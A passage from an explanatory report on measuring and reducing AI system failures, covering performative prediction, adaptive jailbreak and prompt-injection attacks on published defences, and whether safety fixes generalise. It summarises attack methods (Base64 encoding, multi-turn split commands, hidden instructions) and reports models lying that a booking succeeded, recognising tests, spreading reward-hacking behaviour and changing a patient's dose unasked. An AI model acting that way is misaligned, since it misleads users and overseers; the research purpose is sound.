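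The obvious countermeasures worked only partly. Adding safety training data, even as 75% of the mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the test scores. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data reduced the behaviour more. In another setting, where a booking tool kept failing, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie that the booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

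After this kind of training, seeing a chatbot treat 98% of people well no longer gives a developer any evidence about how it treats the other 2%. Forecasts that extrapolate from the riskiest test messages would also fail if none of those messages contained the cues. Testers could send the same request with different user backgrounds and compare the replies, but they would have to guess which details matter.

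The experiment had no real users, and its susceptible group, at 2%, was almost 30 times the share of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. However, Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as the susceptible group shrank. Companies also combine user ratings with other signals. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies as helpful, honest and harmless. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest did not greatly change how often replies were disempowering. This result is less alarming than the 2024 one, but such scoring would not correct the problem.

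### Did the chatbot cause the distress?

Many of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania would show them even if they had never used a chatbot. If 20 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year regardless of what software they use, that is 160,000 people a year among 800 million users, or about 3,000 a week. Many of them would have talked to ChatGPT shortly beforehand.

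In the failure sum, the base rate helps explain p, the share of users who are in distress. The failure rate f depends on how the chatbot replies to them, so the base rate doesn't excuse bad replies. A chatbot that confirms a delusion has failed even if the user already had it.

Collections of bad cases can't show whether chatbots make people ill. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group. They also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed, but that count doesn't show how many similar patients fell ill without using a chatbot. People may also use chatbots more because they are already becoming unwell.

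A randomised comparison would settle much of this. A company could give different versions of a chatbot to randomly chosen groups and count later mental health crises. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 24 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, it would need about 2.2 million people in each group for a year. Most researchers could not recruit that many people, but they would make up less than 1% of ChatGPT's users. The trial would show whether one version is worse than another, but finding out whether chatbots do harm overall requires a group without a chatbot. Moore and colleagues cite such a trial among adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which a chatbot reduced symptoms compared with a waiting list. But its results may not apply to someone who talks to a general-purpose chatbot all night.

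OpenAI could make a weaker comparison without a new experiment by checking whether signs of mania or delusion became more common when the GPT-4o update arrived and less common after it was withdrawn. A stable base rate would not produce that pattern. However, a more agreeable chatbot might encourage people to reveal delusions they already had, and a few days may be too short for new ones to develop. Chat logs alone can't resolve this, because OpenAI doesn't see hospital admissions, and the psychiatrists who do usually don't see the conversations. Researchers would have to link chat logs to admission records, with the patients' consent.

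## Users and attackers who react to the system

Some people write to the shop because of how its chatbot behaves. If it gives refunds easily, people hear about it, and more of them ask for refunds they aren't owed. The shares and failure rates in the sum then depend on the chatbot's behavior, so the staff can't measure them once and treat them as fixed. Attackers are a harder case because they study the chatbot and keep changing their approach until something works.

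### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges high interest, which makes a default more likely.

Let θ (theta) stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

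PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

An ordinary test measures a new model's average loss on data from D(old model), not D(new model). Replaying last year's conversations through a new chatbot has the same limitation. The two losses agree only if people would have written the same things to the new model.

A model can be good in two ways in this setting. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that its own deployment would produce.

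### When repeated retraining settles

Suppose 1% of the bank's borrowers default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds s points of real risk through higher interest. The bank starts by predicting no risk. Every year it replaces its prediction with the default rate it has just observed, so

new estimate = 1 + s × last estimate

| Year | Estimate with s = 0.5 | Estimate with s = 1.2 |
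|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1.75% | 3.64% |
| 4 | 1.88% | 5.37% |
| 5 | 1.94% | 7.44% |
| 10 | 2.00% | 25.96% |

With s = 0.5, each change is half the previous one, and the estimates settle at 2%, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With s = 1.2, each change is 1.2 times the previous one, so the estimates keep growing until the bank stops lending.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

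sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness

Sensitivity, s, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings. Strong convexity measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from their best values. Smoothness limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change. Together they determine how far the best settings move when the data shift. When the condition holds, each round of retraining changes the model less than the last. For a bank that minimises squared error, strong convexity and smoothness are both 2, so the condition is s < 1.

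At or above the limit, retraining never settles in some cases, so the condition can't be relaxed in general. In other cases it can still settle. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real loan records to simulate a bank whose applicants could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. When the bank made small adjustments instead of retraining fully, the model still settled under weak reactions, although none of those reactions met the theoretical condition for that method.

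The shop can't work out the condition for its chatbot, because a large neural network's loss is not convex in its settings. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its settings. This suits a chatbot better because customers see only its replies. The staff would still have to find out how strongly customers react to those replies.

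Retraining can also alternate between the same settings without improving the system. Suppose the staff can check only half of all claims. Each month they retrain the chatbot to check either missing-parcel claims or damaged-goods claims, whichever had more false ones the month before, and the cheats switch to the other kind. Each change fits the previous month's data, but none of them helps. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example in which retraining alternates forever between 0 and 1, although the best setting is one half. In the shop, that would mean checking a random half of each kind of claim.

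### Accurate predictions with bad results

When the bank's estimates settle at 2%, exactly 2% of borrowers default, so retraining would not change the prediction. But if the bank had kept predicting no risk and charging the lowest rate, only 1% would have defaulted.

The stable model is worse even as a forecast. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, its average squared error is 0.0196, compared with 0.0100 for a bank that always predicts zero. Rare defaults are easier to predict than common ones, so the model with the lowest performative risk keeps them rare.

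The optimal model isn't always so benign. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With invented numbers in their formulas, the stable model predicts heads 62.5% of the time and is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, which raises the true probability from 62.5% to 63.3%. Its average error is still lower, because exaggerating the bias makes the coin more predictable. A developer who minimised performative risk could similarly end up with a model that makes its users more predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

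Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are close together if people react weakly and the loss is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) write in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in general. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise states that neither stability nor optimality implies the other. So even if the shop's failure rate has stopped changing after many rounds of repairs, a different chatbot might have a much lower one.

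### People who adapt to a rule

Strategic classification is the special case in which people change their own features to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. The first publishes a rule for classifying people, and the second sees the rule and can then change his features, though doing so takes effort or money.

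Suppose the shop automatically pays $40 refunds to anyone with at least three past orders. In the shop's records, honest claimants all had three or more orders and cheats had fewer, so the rule makes no errors on past data. Once cheats learn the rule, one of them can place three $8 orders, spending $24 to get $40. If the shop requires six orders instead, cheating costs $48, which is more than the refund. But honest customers with three, four or five orders now have to wait for a member of staff.

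The best rule for this game looks too strict on past data, where three orders were enough to separate the groups. A developer who chooses between rules by testing them on that data will therefore choose the wrong one. To choose well, the developer must know what it costs people to adapt. Hardt and colleagues show that for a natural class of costs, a designer can get arbitrarily close to the best result. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the best rule is computationally intractable without such a restriction.

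*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) finds that a decision-maker who only reacts to what people do can let them move first. In one standard setting, where people try to raise their predicted score, both sides prefer the result when the people move first.

### Effects that outlast a model

In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), Brown, Hod and Kalemaj let the data depend on earlier models as well as the one now in use. They point out that different groups learn about a new model and adapt at different speeds, so the data can keep shifting even if the model stays the same.

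For the shop, going back to an old model doesn't immediately bring back the old conditions. Suppose a lenient version of the chatbot attracts 80 extra false claims a month before the staff withdraw it. The posts that recommended the shop are still online, and the extra claims halve each month, to 40, then 20, then 10. During that time, the old chatbot fails more often than its old test results predict. A short trial of a new version misses later reactions, because only the people who adapt fastest have reacted by the time it ends.

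Brown and colleagues assumed that the influence of past models on the data fades at a steady rate. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) instead allows the data to depend on past models in any way.

Users can also react by leaving. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models how the mix of user groups changes according to how accurate the system is for each group. Suppose the shop has two equally large groups of customers, each customer writes once a month, and anyone who gets a bad answer never returns. The chatbot fails 2% of one group and 10% of the other. After a year, 78% of the first group and 28% of the second are left, and the overall failure rate has fallen from 6% to 4.1% even though nobody has improved the chatbot. Repairing a third of its faults would have produced the same fall, so the staff need to track each group's failure rate and how many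 people in each group stop writing.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Perdomo and colleagues list systems in use that seem to be performative. Fraudsters adapt to fraud detection software, police patrols may deter crime in the places where a program predicted it, and recommendations affect what people buy next. They argue for these effects without measuring them, and even their credit experiment simulates the applicants' reactions.

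There is little direct evidence about how ordinary chatbot users react to changes in a system. People asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often in 2025, perhaps because it had given them good advice before, or perhaps because they had grown used to chatbots in general. Williams and colleagues found that a change of model barely affected what people wrote about. This suggests a weak reaction, but none of those models gave anyone a new reason to write, as a tool that issues refunds would.

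A company could measure how people react to a system by randomly assigning them a strict or a lenient version and checking whether the two groups write different things over the next few months. This would capture what people learn from their own conversations but not what they learn from each other, because a forum post about the lenient version also reaches people who have the strict one. To include that effect, the company would have to give different versions to whole countries or language communities.

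The evidence on attackers is much better.

### Attackers look for the worst case

Customers who react to a chatbot mostly want something from it and take the easiest way to get it. An adaptive attacker studies the current defence, looks for an input that gets past it, and tries something else when an attempt fails. The system's average failure rate is a poor guide to whether such an attacker will succeed.

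Suppose one in a million possible messages gets an undeserved refund from the shop's chatbot. A random test of 10,000 messages has a 1% chance of including such a message, and ordinary customers hardly ever send one. An attacker needs to find only one and can then send it every day. The chatbot's failure rate then depends on how often the attacker sends it.

Feedback from failed attempts greatly reduces the number of tries an attacker needs. A combination lock with six digits has a million settings, but a thief who hears a click at each correct digit needs at most 60 tries. An attacker can learn from a chatbot's refusals in a similar way if some refusals come closer to compliance than others.

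Spam filtering was an early case of this problem, and *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) used it as an example. A filter might block 99% of last month's spam. A spammer can open an account that uses the filter, rewrite his message until it arrives, and then send that version to a million people. The filter would still block 99% of the old spam, but it would let every copy of the new message through.

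### Twelve defences that failed

Language models have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in the text a model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues instead let automated attackers adjust to each defence over many attempts, with plenty of computing power.

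| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that screen text | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that attackers aren't supposed to know about | 2 | One bypassed in every case, the other in 76%, or 95% by attackers who knew how it worked |

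Two of the defences that rely on extra instructions had let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed set, and one of the trained models had let through 2%. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, the contestants together succeeded every time, while one of the automated methods succeeded 69% of the time. A case counted as broken if any contestant broke it. That is the right measure for a public chatbot, where one person can find an attack and post it for everyone else, but it doesn't show that a typical contestant could have broken every defence alone.

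A success in the table could come at the end of a long search, so the percentages are not the chance that a single hostile message gets through. Some automated attackers could also see how confident a filter was in its decision, which outsiders usually can't. The team used different tests for different defences, so readers can't use the table to rank them. The researchers say they studied only whether each defence broke, not how hard it was to break.

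They still think filters are useful, because they stop unsophisticated attacks. The main lesson is that a test on known attacks doesn't limit the failure rate against an adaptive attacker, who deliberately looks for attacks outside the test's distribution. If the shop's chatbot blocks all 3,000 attacks from a published collection, the rule of three limits its failure rate to 0.1% only for attacks drawn from the same distribution. The developers may also have trained the chatbot on that collection, which would make the 0.1% figure unreliable even for similar attacks.

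Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust. At best, it can show that people who know how the defence works tried hard to break it and failed. Some developers have let outsiders test in this way. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and unreleased versions of its safeguards. Anthropic showed government testers the scores that its filters assigned to their attacks. Testers who break a defence can still report how long it took.

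### Making attacks more expensive

A defence that someone can break may still be useful if breaking it takes long enough. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. Testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tested. For one leading system, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, this took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

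The UK government announced this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The comparison covers only two systems, and AISI stresses that progress is uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He estimates that models anyone can download are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Their developers also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

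In AISI's data, more capable models did not reliably resist attacks better, and ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work companies put into their defences. This gives the shop a reason not to expect a more capable model to be safer, but it also means that work on defences improves robustness.

Whether seven hours is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose a thief values his time at $200 an hour and gains $40 from each false refund. An attack that takes ten minutes to develop costs him $33, which the first refund covers, but one that takes seven hours costs $1,400, which takes 35 refunds to recover. If the staff notice the pattern and close the gap after 20 refunds, he loses $600. The defence and the quick repair both matter, because an attack that keeps working can repay even a large investment.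 Seven hours of work won't deter someone who wants to build a weapon.

Expert hours are also a less stable measure than they look, because software can do some of the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Newer figures from developers suggest that defenses have improved further. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that on its own set of jailbreak tests for hacking requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attacker drew independent attempts from that set, they would need about 12 on average to succeed against Astra and between two and three against Sol. Ten attempts against Astra would give them a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. The refusal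 rate also doesn't measure how many hours it takes to invent an attack that isn't in the set.

OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and with new rounds of automated attacks. The first test checks whether earlier fixes still work, and the second is closer to what Nasr and colleagues ask for.

Claims from outside a company need checking too. In June 2026 a researcher said he had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon after its release. According to Kovacs of SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and a review can miss the same attacks that the safeguards missed.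 But its point about public information is fair, because an answer that a model should have refused may still be useless to an attacker.

Stronger defences make things harder for honest users, like the shop's customers with only four past orders. Anthropic said it expected to block high-risk hacking requests to Fable 5, including ones that security professionals make every day when testing a client's systems with permission. The requests can look the same whoever sends them, so the company planned to keep blocking them until it had better ways to give access only to people it knows to be legitimate.

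## Whether a fix for past failures works on new ones

Much of a fix's value depends on how many failures it prevents besides the one that prompted it. For example, once the staff learn that the man used an order number to get his former wife's address from the shop's chatbot, they can stop him from repeating the trick in several ways. Only some of those fixes would also stop him from finding out which pick-up point is holding her parcel.

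### What each fix depends on

| Fix | Example from the shop | What it depends on | Does it stop the question about the pick-up point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a known pattern | A filter rejects requests to confirm an address from an order number | The next failure looks like the last one | No |
| Training a disposition | Retraining makes the chatbot protect customers' personal details | The model applies the lesson outside the training examples | Perhaps |
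| Monitoring for an outcome | Staff get an alert when a reply contains a home address | Someone has named the harmful outcome and the monitor recognises it | No, because a pick-up point isn't a home address |
| Removing a permission | The chatbot can't open an order until its owner logs in | The lock covers every route to the data | Yes |

The filter is quick to build and easy to check, but it catches little beyond the wording that prompted it. The alert works whatever caused the leak, so it would also catch a home address that the chatbot copied from a courier's letter. But it covers only outcomes somebody thought of beforehand, and if it arrives after the reply, it is too late to help the woman.

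The login requirement should prevent the widest range of new failures, because it works regardless of why the chatbot tries to open the order, even if the cause is a trick nobody has thought of. The drawback is that people who ordered without an account can no longer ask about their parcels. It also can't help when the harmful action and the useful one need the same permission. For example, if a logged-in customer lies about a broken vase, the chatbot can pay him a refund without exceeding its permissions.

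Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training can't make an agent's actions safe. In their view, harm comes from actions that use authority the user didn't grant, and the text the model reads doesn't show what the user granted. They recommend least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires, with checks outside the model. Their argument is convincing when the information is missing. For example, no amount of training would let the chatbot know whether the person typing is the woman or her former husband. The argument is less convincing when the conversation reveals the harm, as when someone uses several messages to build up a command that deletes a whole disk.

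Staff can tell which cases a filter or a login check covers by reading its rules. They can't do this for a fix made through training, so they have to measure how well it works on new failures.

### Abilities that spread further than safety training

A language model first learns from an enormous and varied collection of text. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer and less varied examples, so the model can do many things in settings where it was never trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term mismatched generalization for failures in which a model's ability carries over to an unusual input but its safety training doesn't. For example, Claude v1.3 refused a harmful request in plain English but answered it when it was encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

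Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming material, so the developers already knew about these failures and had worked on them. Attacks based on mismatched generalization and competing objectives succeeded on all 32. Competing objectives arise when a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse.

Those models are long out of date, but the reasoning still applies to newer ones. If a model's abilities widen faster than its safety training, more of what it can do falls outside that training. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that making models larger won't solve the problem and may make it worse. Their evidence for the cause is indirect. They used the idea to design successful attacks, but they couldn't inspect the companies' training data to confirm that it lacked examples like these attacks.

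An agent's own history can also be an unusual input. *History Anchors* (2026) reports that a record of earlier unsafe actions can steer a model towards further unsafe ones, even if the model refuses harmful instructions in many other settings. Stronger models were more affected. The paper tentatively suggests that safety training teaches models to judge the current request, while they treat the record as a demonstration of how to behave. This matters for agents because their software routinely gives them long logs of earlier actions, some taken by other models.

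In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found a different gap using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. One asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the patient's record. All 19 open models tested scored poorly on safety, which Plaut takes as a sign that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agent tasks.

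The training had to generalize to a very different situation. The setting had changed from chatting to taking actions, and the right response had changed too. Learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily teach a model to ask a doctor for a missing number.

### New tools and new attacks

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, tested training where the gap between past and new failures was narrower. Their attacks split a harmful task over several messages. In one example, the first two messages each ask for code that returns part of a deletion command, and the third asks the agent to join the parts and run them.

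The researchers gave the model each harmful task openly, in a single request, and collected its safe responses. They then trained an add-on, without changing the model, to make it give the same response when the task arrived in pieces. Before every action, the add-on compresses the conversation so far into a short summary in the model's internal code and feeds it to the model.

They trained it on 55 tasks involving files, then tested it on 295 tasks in eight other domains, including databases, online shops and a discussion forum. They also tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the fix. The file column includes the training tasks.

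| Model | Files | Eight other domains | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.7% → 2.9% | 59.0% → 6.1% | 20.7% → 13.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 78.6% → 0% | 41.0% → 0% | 17.1% → 11.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 75.7% → 12.9% | 63.4% → 6.8% | 4.1% → 3.5% |

The fix lowered the success rate of attacks by at least 89% in the eight other domains, but by only 15% to 37% for hidden instructions. Dai and colleagues present both results as evidence that the fix generalises, though the second is much weaker. In the eight domains, only the tools changed. The attacks still came from the user in pieces, and the agent ran on the same software. The AgentDojo test of hidden instructions changed the source of the attack, its form and the software at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

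The fix caused no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The researchers also tried to weaken the fix by adding up to eight harmless requests before the harmful one, but this had little effect across 30 tasks. This test was much milder than the adaptive attacks Nasr and colleagues used to break 12 defences.

### The same training with opposite effects

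A fix can also help one model and harm another. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to plan, decide whether a safety check was needed, and then act or refuse. They trained the models on tasks from one benchmark and tested them on four others with different tools and environments. The tests were moderately different from the training, because the training had already included harmful requests and injected instructions.

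Qwen2.5-7B improved on most of the safety measures. Its score for carrying out harmful tasks fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and the success rate of direct injections, in which the attacker's instruction is in the user's message, fell from 55% to 42%. Phi-4 got worse on the same tests. Its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, and the success rate rose from 19% to 28% for direct injections and from 28% to 39% for injections hidden in tool output.

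Phi-4 was very cautious before the training, refusing 43% of harmless tasks in one benchmark. The training cut this to 19% but also seems to have removed some useful caution. Agarwal and colleagues describe the overall result as robust generalization across models, which is hard to reconcile with Phi-4's results on injections. On a separate privacy benchmark, both Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 leaked less private information after the training, although Phi-4 also became less helpful.

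The explicit safety check appears to matter. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B without it, the model refused 59% of harmful tasks instead of 87%. If the shop's supplier offers a similar fix, the staff still have to test it on their own model, because good results on another model don't show whether it will make theirs better or worse.

### Training on several versions of a failure

The clearest evidence on why some training carries over comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In its experiment, AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, in small open models. For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once, without seeing the test questions.

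The researchers then tested the top-ranked method on a benchmark that the agents had never worked on, and it beat the untrained model for all ten failures. For prompt injection, the unseen benchmark involved tool use, while the agents had worked on text tasks, so training on text can sometimes improve a model's actions. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly still worked when another AI system invented new scenarios and talked to the model for up to five turns.

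For all these tests, Chen and colleagues chose unseen benchmarks with the same underlying mechanism as the original failure. They note that a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies because someone tells it to. Their results therefore show that training can carry over to new versions of a known failure, but not that it prevents new kinds of failure.

Even this much transfer largely disappeared when the agents worked on only one benchmark. The researchers measured improvement as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

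gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If the shop's chatbot resisted 40% of attacks before training and 70% afterwards, the training closed half the gap to 100%. In the experiment, the method that did best on one prompt injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

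A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave similar results. Three teams of agents each worked on a different benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on that benchmark. But when the researchers tried each team's winning method on three other benchmarks, the average score changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The shop should therefore collect varied examples before retraining the chatbot. A thousand rewordings of the former husband's first request might teach it only to refuse that request. Adding examples with a fake courier, a nosy neighbour and a letter containing hidden instructions gives it a better chance of learning to protect the address.

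The staff also have to include harmless requests in their tests, because if they look only at past failures, they may choose a chatbot that turns away almost everyone. On two of the jailbreak benchmarks, the researchers rejected some methods for making the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80% and 95% of the gap on average, compared with 29% and 43% for the accepted ones.

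Doing better on known failures doesn't always mean doing better on new ones. For deception, Chen and colleagues tested four methods from different points in the ranking on new scenarios, scored from 1 (safest) to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, even though it had improved the benchmark results. One from the middle scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. Four methods are too few to show exactly where the benefit ends, but the results are a reason to keep testing the chatbot on new scenarios while improving it on old ones.

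### Whether a fix survives later training

Developers can undo an old fix when they retrain a model for another purpose. Earlier research on chat models found that even harmless training data could weaken refusals. Plaut tested whether this also happens in agents by training four open models to act safely on ToolEmu and then training them to be more helpful.

He compared their safety after both rounds with that of models trained only on safety and models trained only on helpfulness:

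share that survives = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

If a model scored 2.5 on the benchmark's 0-to-3 scale after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, then 0.84 points of the 1.0-point difference would remain, or 84%. These scores are invented, but 84% was Plaut's actual average, with results from 64% to 105% depending on the model and the training settings.

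The figure shows that the fix lasted, but it provides little evidence of whether the fix works on other kinds of tasks. The test tasks were new to the models, and a different AI judge scored them, but they came from the same benchmark as the training tasks. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo the fix. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of the gains in helpfulness survived safety training, which fits that explanation.

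Across all the training runs, the models that gained most in safety also tended to lose most in helpfulness. Some example solutions in the training data were both safe and helpful, such as looking up the patient's records and then asking for the new dose, but none of the trained models was reliably both.

### Teaching reasons and principles

A principle could in theory cover cases that no list of examples includes. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes growing interest in teaching models the reasons for good behaviour. It cites *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents that explain these reasons.

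One reason to think a fix for past failures could work on new ones is that bad behaviour can spread far beyond its training examples. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to misbehave in one narrow setting also starts to misbehave in unrelated ones. Good behaviour might spread the same way, but that doesn't necessarily follow.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* also cites research on misbehaviour that spreads after training rewards a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks. A remedy called inoculation reduced the spread. This typically involves telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to treat the exploit as breaking rules.

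*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares models trained on three kinds of written rules: rules grounded in values, rules assigned to the model, and bare rules. The table shows the results after reinforcement learning on the rules, with OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b for comparison.

| Model | Subtly misaligned answers to questions | Harmful actions in agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.0% | 2.4% |
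| Rules grounded in values | 40.5% | 3.7% |
| Assigned rules | 15.0% | 9.6% |
| Bare rules | 32.5% | 6.5% |

Of the three models, the one with value-based rules took the fewest harmful actions in the agent tests, at a rate not clearly higher than gpt-oss-20b's. But it also gave the most misaligned answers to questions, where the model with assigned rules did best. Which rules look better therefore depends on the test. None of the three models did better than gpt-oss-20b on either test, so this experiment doesn't support the hope that principles carry over more reliably than examples.

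### Why some fixes carry over

The best-supported explanation is variety in the training examples, because Chen and colleagues tested it directly. Training on several versions of a failure helped with new versions, while training on one version mostly didn't. However, they tested this on only two of their ten failures, and the prompt injection result comes from a single team of agents.

A second explanation is that a fix carries over more easily when the model can already produce the right response and only has to do so in more situations. This is conjecture, but Dai and colleagues provide some support for it. Their add-on worked best when they trained it on the model's own safe responses. None of 30 test attacks then succeeded, compared with 37% when another model, Kimi-K2.5, wrote the responses.

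They also compared responses written by two other models. Both sets produced a safe stop 84% of the time on the training cases. On new cases, one set did so 80% of the time and the other 67%. So two fixes that look equally good on past failures may differ on new ones, although the difference here was only about 11 cases out of 88.

How much the new setting differs from the old one probably matters too. Training carried over well to new tools when the form of attack stayed the same, and less well when the attack came from another source. But no study varied these factors separately, so the idea that the form of attack matters more than the tools is also conjecture.

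Some of the apparent transfer could come from models recognising the unfamiliar benchmarks as tests, as with OpenAI's training against covert actions. In some experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the models more aware of being tested, but most of the other results lack this safeguard.

The shop can measure how well a fix works on new kinds of failure by holding back some of its own failures. Suppose its log contains five kinds of privacy leak. The staff retrain the chatbot on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each kind has been left out once. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 2% on the kinds used in training but only to 8% on those left out, the fix is a quarter as effective on a new kind. OpenAI's replay of its long-running model's incidents couldn't measure that difference.

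Such a test can show that a fix is too narrow, but it covers only leaks similar enough to end up in the same log. The log has no refund failures to hold back for testing, so for those the staff have to rely more on the cap and the permission checks at first.

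## Keeping use within tested conditions

The staff have no record of refund failures to learn from, so they could start by letting the chatbot refund at most $40 in total to each logged-in customer, and only while someone is on duty. They could relax these limits as evidence accumulates. Self-driving car companies have worked this way for years, and their experience shows what such limits can and can't do.

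### Operational design domains

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developers designed it to work. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) takes this definition from ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) lists environment, geography, traffic and type of road among the conditions for a car. For the shop's chatbot, the conditions could include who may use it, which tools it has, how much it may pay out and how long a conversation may last.

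Developers may design a car for conditions in which they have hardly tested it, so keeping the car within the conditions it was designed for doesn't ensure that its use stays within tested ones. Developers also have to define those conditions by things that software can check. A car's software can easily check its location and the time of day, but it can't reliably detect that a situation is unlike any in its tests.

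ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, for example because the designers overlooked a situation. It divides situations into four areas.

| Area | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | The car stops at a red light on a dry street | Keep it that way |
| Known, hazardous | Snow hides the lane markings | Improve the car or keep it off snowy roads |
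| Unknown, hazardous | The car drives past stopped school buses, and nobody has noticed | Test until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Unknown, not hazardous | The car would correctly give way to a carnival float, but nobody has tried it | Nothing urgent |

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of situations in it, not their risk. One common unknown hazard can matter more than a thousand rare ones. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous situations there are or how often they occur.

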